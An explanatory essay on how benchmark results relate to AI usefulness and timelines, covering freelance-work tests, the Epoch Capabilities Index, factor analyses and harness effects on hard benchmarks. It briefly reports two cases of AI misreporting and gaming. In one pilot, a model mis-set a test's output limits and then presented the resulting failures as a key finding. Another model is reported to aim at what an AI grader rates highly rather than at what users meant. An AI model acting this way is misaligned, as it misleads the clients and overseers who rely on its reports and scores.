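# Which AI capabilities best predict real-world usefulness and timelines

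## What is being predicted, and from what

Companies, governments and forecasters use the results of AI tests to estimate two things that no test measures directly: how much paid work AI systems can do today, and when they will reach larger milestones, such as doing most of the jobs that people now do at a computer. These estimates are less reliable than the test results themselves, because a test samples a small, tidy part of what a worker does, and some of the abilities that tests measure carry over to paid work much better than others.

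An AI model can set a record in mathematics and still fall short of paid professionals on most projects in a test of freelance work. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the scale that the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine the results of mathematics tests, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the same model stood at 20.8% in the ranking of 10 November, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). This means that human judges found its finished work at least as good as a paid professional's on about one project in five. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best result on the index at 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable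 5. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the November ranking with 41.3%.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a defined AI milestone, and people with short timelines put most of the probability on the next few years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that models "keep getting more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but grow "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He attributed this difference to models lacking every new employee's capacity to pick up skills on the job.

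The remark has held up only in part. The best result on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% between October 2025 and November 2026, so progress there was not slow. Patel's timeline was long only by the AI industry's standards, since he expected machines to be able to do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two. But the leading model still fell short on most of the projects, and finishing freelance projects is only one kind of usefulness.

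### Models, harnesses and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. These models are large neural networks that take in text and images and produce text. To act on a computer, even just to open a file, a model needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

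In the freelance test, software called a harness takes a screenshot of a desktop computer and sends it to the model. The model replies with a click or some typing, which the harness carries out before sending a new screenshot. This loop can run for up to 24 hours, and a separate AI agent inspects the result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger harnesses, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the harnesses.

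Developers train these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the prediction error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Because this second stage needs a score, developers rely on checkable tasks, whose success a program can decide, such as a proof, a numerical answer or code with tests.

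Forecasters can extrapolate further from pretraining results than from reinforcement learning results. Patel points out that pretraining error fell along a regular curve as developers increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need a million times more computing power to produce a gain the size of one GPT generation. Ord inferred this from a few charts for an older series of OpenAI models, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the lack of a well-established trend still makes forecasting harder.

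Reinforcement learning also has narrower targets. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, and he quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to experts who write questions and worked answers for the abilities that benchmarks measure. The newsletter Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argued in early 2025 that AI models quickly approach 100% on benchmarks because tasks with easily measured success are also the easiest to train on. A mathematics problem with a definite answer is easier to use for both training and testing than an advertising video for a tree surgeon, which probably explains part of the gap between models' records in mathematics and their results on freelance work.

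### Four outcomes that forecasts run together

The least demanding kind of usefulness is help to a person who checks the work. The person hands over a task, reads the draft that comes back and repairs it. Let *d* be the time the task would take without AI, *c* the time needed to give instructions and check the draft, *r* the time needed to repair a faulty draft, and *q* the chance that the draft is faulty. The help saves time whenever

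*c* + *q* × *r* < *d*.

Suppose the task takes an hour by hand, instructing and checking take 10 minutes, and a repair takes 40. The person then saves 10 minutes even if every draft is faulty. Something like this may already happen in offices. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their employer, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task, though the team grants that such drafts can be helpful.

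Checked help thus needs broad knowledge, speed and some grasp of what the user wants, but not high reliability or lasting memory. A more intelligent model is not necessarily better at grasping what the user wants. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user asked for. That is one reviewer's verdict, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

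When an AI system completes a project unsupervised, nobody corrects its work along the way. A client supplies a brief and some files, then accepts or rejects the finished result. The system therefore has to stay reliable over many steps, operate professional software, and notice its own mistakes. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who spotted the setting could have corrected it and rerun the test, but a client who saw only the final report would have drawn a false conclusion. However, if the brief is complete, the system doesn't need to remember past clients or get along with colleagues.

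Speeding up AI research takes a narrower set of skills: writing code, running experiments and, for the larger gains, choosing which experiments are worth running. An AI system could therefore speed up research while remaining bad at making slide presentations. Patel argues that if developers expected to automate their own research soon, they would not bother to train models in office skills one by one. The argument seems weak, since office skills can bring in revenue in the meantime.

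A firmer limit on research comes from what computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 60% of research work ten times faster, research as a whole runs about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 2.5 times, because the other 40% would take people as long as before. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, bases its slow scenario on this limit. In that scenario, AI only doubles the pace of the researchers looking for the next breakthrough, because so much of their work is hard to divide into well-defined problems. Research can therefore speed up long before it is fully automated, but a large acceleration requires AI to do the less well-defined work too.

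Replacing most remote workers is the most demanding outcome, because a remote job includes many projects and other work as well. Second Thoughts listed abilities that such jobs seemed to require and that the models of early 2025 lacked, including learning a new job, knowing when to ask for help and from whom, keeping track of a complicated project, and setting priorities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the list is a better guide to what jobs require than to what AI now lacks. Replacing remote workers doesn't require physical skill or, for most jobs, research-level mathematics.

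Writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for different points along this range. Patel means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines it as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of all economic activity, including physical work and jobs that do not exist yet. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, requires only that AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and notes that this leaves out most actual jobs. By that measure, it judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. In the same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The two verdicts are compatible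 because Epoch's standard covers everything an employer expects, not just tasks.

Replacement also has two dates, when it becomes feasible and when it happens. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2025 that the second comes decades after advances in the technology, as it did with electricity and computing, because firms must build products, retrain staff and reorganise. It adds that "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work" describes a state of the world, not a property of an AI system alone. Patel calls slow adoption an excuse for missing capabilities. Borrowing an example from Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once and that a truly humanlike AI would do so even faster.

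The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Patel's example is a system that learns a job as a person does, while AI Snake Oil mostly describes systems that need a product built around them for each trade. If on-the-job learning is missing, both accounts imply slow adoption. A measured capability can help predict the feasible date, but predicting the lag after it also requires evidence about firms and laws.

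The same weakness can prevent one of these outcomes and barely affect another. Suppose an AI system handles ledgers well but loses every correction when a session ends. In March, the owner of a building firm explains that fuel bought on a certain card is private spending, and in April the system books the fuel as a business cost again. A bookkeeper who uses the system for first drafts can strike out the entry in seconds. An accountant who needs last year's ledger put in order once can include the rule in the instructions. But a firm that has let its bookkeeper go will see this error every month, along with all the others it has already corrected, until someone writes down every such rule or goes back to checking the books. An inability to prove new theorems, by contrast, would make some research impossible but wouldn't affect the bookkeeping.

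### What makes a good predictor

A measured capability predicts one of these outcomes well if the two correlate across models, the correlation holds over time, and it is hard to raise the capability without also raising the outcome.

Tracking across models means that the models with higher scores also do better at the work. Respectable measures can rank the same models differently. Lee reports GPT-6 Astra's record score of 170 on Epoch AI's combined scale for mathematics. On the software engineering scale it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, so a forecaster's ranking of the two would depend on which scale they used. GPT-6 Astra leads the November freelance ranking by 20.8% to 17.9%, but that is a difference of only about seven projects out of 240, and the two models are level on Epoch's office tasks. Finding out which scale better predicts performance at the work would in any case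 require test scores and work outcomes for many models, not just two.

A measure can rank today's models correctly and still mislead about next year's, because the link between score and outcome may change. Patel admits he made this mistake. If in 2020 he had seen Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It had the general understanding and reasoning he once thought sufficient, but the jobs required more. Timelines depend on a stable link more than on the other two properties, because forecasting a date means extending the link to models that do not exist yet.

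The third property guards against training to the test. AI Snake Oil argues that defining AGI by benchmarks rewards developers for raising scores whether or not the system becomes useful, and Hong and colleagues compare some models to a student coached for a university entrance exam. The problem extends beyond multiple-choice questions. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant.

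Tests built from real commissions should be harder to coach for, because the surest way to raise the score is to deliver work a client would accept. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of digital work, including the Remote Labor Index, and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. They also warned that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of a whole profession. If a model did well on all three, a client would have good reason to let it do a project unsupervised, but a building firm would have much less reason to replace its bookkeeper with it.

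## Check whether one general score is enough

Most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within one to three years, because those models approach the maximum score. Following AI progress for longer requires a measure that links old benchmarks to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving each model a single score, and by mid-2026 it combined results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

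A forecaster could ignore the separate results for mathematics, coding and office work if this general score captured everything that matters about a model. Whether it does depends on how closely these abilities correlate, both over time and among models released at the same time.

### How the index joins benchmarks together

The index borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

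expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For two models with capabilities of 140 and 150, the formula gives these expected scores:

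| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gap on the index corresponds to a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models sharply near its difficulty level, but gives almost the same score to all models far above that level, and to all models far below it.

The formula can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score. A score of 59% on WeirdML implies a capability of about 150, and so does a score of 72% on ARC-AGI. Two models can therefore get the same index value without taking the same test, if enough other models took both tests to show how hard each one is. Difficulty also explains why one model's scores can differ so much within a subject. In data from Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a mock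 school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

Real scores rarely agree this closely. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, as expected for a capability of 150, but 39% on WeirdML, as expected for a capability of 140. The capability that minimises the squared errors is about 148.4. It is closer to 150 because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability, which gives them more weight in the fit. At 148.4, the formula predicts 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML, so the single number understates the model's puzzle score by 7 percentage points and overstates its programming score by 17.

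Epoch now estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the rise in the index over the years comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer models are better.

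The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledged that this is not literally true. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors were partly systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

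### How closely the benchmarks agree

Epoch AI used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, to measure how closely 17 benchmarks agree. A value of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders have no consistent relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics. But some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, so the individual values are imprecise.

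Another check is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of models up to 2025, the largest component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so doing well on almost any benchmark raised a model's score on it. Researchers call this kind of component a general capability factor. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they were.

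The next component explained much less of the variation between models and was only borderline significant. Good results at operating a computer and completing simulated office tasks raised a model's value on it, while good results at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics lowered it. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Although small, this component separates office work from advanced mathematics, a distinction an employer would care about.

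Epoch offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the industry's spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though models might generalise well from such data.

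The two explanations imply different forecasts. If capability is deep, a rising index suggests that models are also getting better at work for which nobody trained them. If it is contingent, models get better at each kind of work only as long as someone pays to improve them at it. A new test of some unusual skill could help decide between the two explanations, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on and so can't be sure which skills are unusual.

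Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra can therefore lead in mathematics but trail Claude Fable 5.1 in software. But the scaling makes all the versions rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software.

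### How release dates inflate the agreement

Nearly every recent model beats nearly every model from several years ago, whatever the test. Two benchmarks can therefore agree closely across a long period even if they disagree about the models on sale today. The following invented scores show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 15 |
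| B | 2024 | 24 | 22 |
| C | 2024 | 27 | 11 |
| D | 2024 | 31 | 18 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 74 | 68 |
| G | 2026 | 78 | 55 |
| H | 2026 | 83 | 64 |

The rank correlation between mathematics and office work is 0.76 across all eight models, but it is zero among the four models from 2024 and also among the four from 2026. A firm choosing between models E to H could not use their mathematics scores to predict their ranking in office work. Model G, for example, is second best at mathematics and worst at office work.

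Two benchmarks are more likely to correlate when they cover models from a longer period, and Epoch acknowledges that this affects its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

The shared trend is more than a statistical error, because the invented models of 2026 are better at office work than those of 2024, and a forecaster wants to predict that kind of improvement. But the trend supports a forecast only while the two abilities remain linked, and that link could weaken if developers found mathematics easier to train and put less effort into office work.

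In real data, release dates seem to explain some of the general factor but not all of it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on his five core benchmarks, the largest component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict, the largest component still explained 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to be unusually good on the others.

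Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer grants that the last group is too small to confirm a second factor. When he instead kept the earlier models in the group and added new ones in order of release, the share stayed above 90%. The older benchmarks were also nearing their ceilings by the time the later models came out, and small differences near a ceiling are noisy. The data therefore give little reason to believe that the general factor has collapsed.

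Krakauer also found that once he removed the general factor, benchmarks for harder reasoning tended to move in the opposite direction from those for routine arithmetic and coding. The calculation produces much of this apparent trade-off between skills automatically. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a common component, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to nearly zero for each model, so the average correlation between them must be close to −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. This negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the grouping of the benchmarks may still be real.

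### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Some benchmarks imitate paid work more closely than exams do. If they measured a distinct ability, a general score would be a poor substitute for them. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many*, using a public ranking of AI models from 6 July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which uses professional tasks, and tests of work in a computer terminal and of banking support. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

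Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. In a three-factor analysis, the general factor accounted for 74.5% of this shared variation, and for 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, the data supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor. They did group together when he set the number of factors to three, but he treats this as a hypothesis for later work.

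He then tested whether several factors predict better than one average. He hid the scores on one economic benchmark and tried to predict them from the other 11 benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it remained when he kept only one configuration of each model.

This result came from linear learners, which add up their inputs with different weights. With tree learners, which repeatedly split the models into groups to make predictions, the single average did better than the three factors. The linear learners were more accurate overall, so their result should count for more, but the advantage of the three factors is modest because it depends on the choice of learner. With linear learners, using several factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic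 benchmarks, so the extra information doesn't seem to reflect an ability specific to paid work.

The two tests are compatible, because a pattern can be too weak to count as a separate factor in 96 configurations and still improve a prediction slightly. For a rough ranking, one general score contains most of the information in these benchmarks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he left the other three in the data, so his results don't show how well purely academic tests would predict economic ones. The results also cover only benchmark scores, not work that a client has accepted or rejected.

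Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release period when choosing between them, which removes the inflation that comes from comparing old models with new ones. This is good advice for a buyer, but a forecaster also needs to compare models across years, because a timeline depends on how abilities change from one generation to the next.

### Where a single scale breaks down

A single scale describes test results less well when people are included alongside models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. A single ranking can't place people both above and below those models.

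A four-axis version of the index, from August 2026, deals with this by scoring every model and every group of human test-takers separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-and-answer tests. By then the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge. On puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and on long tasks they were roughly level with a skilled generalist. The four axes also predicted held-back scores much better than a single axis did.

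The human comparisons are much less certain than the ranking of models. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores. Getting a stable answer required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long tasks, where only a handful of human measurements exist. A claim that AI matches skilled workers on such tasks therefore depends heavily on a few results.

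The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, describes a more basic problem that adding axes doesn't solve. Factor analysis finds only the abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, it can't appear as a factor. This matters for usefulness because a job may depend on an ability that all current models lack, such as remembering a correction from last month. A factor analysis of today's models could then find a strong general factor without showing that this ability was missing.

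The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates each question by how much of each ability it requires. A model's results then show how demanding a question it can handle on each ability. The team used these profiles to predict whether 15 models would correctly answer individual questions from unfamiliar tasks. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team first released this work in March 2025, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how well it would predict the performance of models from late 2026. The method also depends on choosing the right abilities, though an ability that every model lacks can still appear as a low score.

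### Why capability has no natural unit

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. By the same logic, a ten-point gain would be twice as large as a five-point gain. However, the *FAQ* adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

Lewis (2026) rejects even this limited claim in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that the distances on the index come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. Under that curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as one from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Lewis notes that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the data about as well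 as the S-shaped curve, so we can't tell from the scores which distances are right.

The choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, as he accepts. The correlation between models' index values and their ranks is about 0.97. He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Since 2024, researchers have introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models released at about the same time. In the version of the index he examined, the newer benchmarks separated models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 could therefore come from the change in tests.

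Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could look the same. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index since the version he describes. But his general objection doesn't depend on these details. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would keep the models in the same order but change how fast they appear to improve. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore needs evidence from outside the index, such as the amount of work that models complete.

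A forecaster doesn't need a natural unit if there is enough data on the outcome itself. A shopkeeper can learn from experience how sales vary with temperature without believing that 30°C is "twice as hot" as 15°C. Similarly, past results could show what share of some kind of work models complete at each index value. Beyond the range those results cover, the forecast again depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

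### From a ranking to a level

The index is most reliable for comparing models with very different scores, especially models from different generations, on work that resembles the benchmarks. It is less useful for choosing between two leading models released in the same month, because their plausible score ranges may overlap and their strengths may differ. Scores for individual fields help with that choice, but a trial on the work itself helps more.

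A model's position in the ranking doesn't show how well it will do a particular job. If we treat the job as another benchmark in Epoch's formula, the share of the work a model completes depends on the job's difficulty and slope as well as the model's capability. Suppose a model that scores 150 does 20% of a firm's bookkeeping tasks acceptably, and the firm wants to know when a model will do 80% of them. That model would need to score about 13 points higher if the job has the same slope as ARC-AGI, or about 35 points higher if it has the same slope as WeirdML. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so the firm would have to wait for about two-thirds of that improvement in the first case and nearly twice that improvement in the second.

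To find out which, the firm would have to test models of different capabilities on its own books, and it would learn little while all of them fail. Ho and colleagues think that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and sit on the flat part of the curve. A job that no model can yet do poses the same problem, so a forecaster who relied on the index alone could expect the job to be automated much later than it will be. The forecaster could also expect automation too early if the job requires an ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

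## What a record on a hard benchmark shows

Researchers built FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 to be hard for AI, and in 2026 the best models came close to the maximum on both. The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, it rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September with one harness and 99.9% with another. GPT-6 Astra achieved all the September scores. These gains could mean that AI is getting better at work in general, or only at the kinds of problem that suit a benchmark.

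### How models came to solve the hardest mathematics problems

Epoch AI does not publish the FrontierMath problems. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model gets credit for a correct answer without proving it. Models may search the web and run code, since looking up mathematics papers doesn't reveal the answers.

In two runs on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems each time, but not the same six, for a total of eight. A difference of one or two problems between models may therefore be luck.

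Epoch AI also tried to estimate how many FrontierMath problems the models of that period could solve by running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Adding every other model's runs brought the share to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that even endless repetition would leave it below 70%. Repeated runs can show the limits of existing models, but these were little help in predicting how the next generation would score. By June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on the three easier tiers, and Fable 5 scored about 88% on Tier 4.

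Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grading program. In June it released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together about two-fifths of the benchmark. Scores rose for all models and their order stayed much the same, so the old errors had probably penalised correct answers.

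The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. But models had already made large gains on the old version, where GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. The corrected Tier 4 has just over 40 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is about four problems. Astra's score is also so high that a better model would have almost no room to improve on it.

### How models learned games without instructions

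The abstract, turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. A player has to try out actions, work out the rules, infer the goal and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it first tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions among the players who finished. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with this median, so a model that works out the rules quickly scores higher than one that finds the solution by trying everything.

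With the more favourable harness and its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing much more trial and error than people, even after they could finish the games. The median player is not a very demanding standard, though, since many practised puzzle-solvers would presumably beat it too.

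ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write, such as Astra's "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from these notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

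The table shows Astra's score and the total cost of the test, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
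| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, probably because the model didn't have to repeat the same reasoning. With the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, so effort alone doesn't explain the results.

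The most relevant score for a buyer is the one from the harness closest to the one they will use. For a firm that runs Astra through OpenAI's own software, with the hidden reasoning preserved, that is the 99.9%. A firm whose own software connects to several developers' models and passes along only visible notes may get something closer to the 62.7%. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is unsound because Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one.

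A forecaster needs scores from the Standard harness to measure the trend. Within six months, the record rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% with Claude Opus 5, released in July, and then to 62.7% with Astra. Changing the harness added another 37 points without any change to the model, which is more than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra. A model can therefore score low with a simple harness even if it has abilities that better software would reveal. This may also apply to the 0.5% from March, so it would be wrong to measure the speed of progress from that score to 99.9%.

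### The case for general progress

The best reason to take these records seriously is that memorisation can't easily explain them. A model can't have memorised the rules of a game it has never encountered. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not as proof of AGI.

FrontierMath is a less simple case because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers in training, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20 withheld problems. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Both differences could be due to chance.

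GPT-6 Astra's record is even harder to attribute to leaked answers because the model missed only about one problem. If the corrected set has a similar share of hidden problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them.

Gains on many different tests at once also suggest that a model has become more capable in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests, and Astra did better on nearly all of them. The score for transcribing printed sheet music of string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Few customers would pay for that skill, so the gain may be a by-product of better vision and reasoning. But OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and it may have trained the model on sheet music.

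Older evidence suggests the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast as before. Leading developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning at roughly that time. If such training improved only the practised tasks, faster progress on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks would be surprising. However, the change in benchmarks that Lewis describes might explain some of the acceleration.

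### The case for narrow progress

Benchmark designers and AI developers both prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that designers usually choose questions with clear, verifiable answers. Since developers train their models on the same kind of task, gains on different benchmarks of this kind are not independent evidence. For example, training a model on tasks in a computer terminal could raise its scores on every benchmark that uses one without making it better at advising a client.

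OpenAI's own results fit this explanation fairly well. Here are some of the scores, together with the way each test decides success:

| Test | How graders decide success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | Program runs tests | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (office software) | Program checks the final state | 18.1% | 41.4% |
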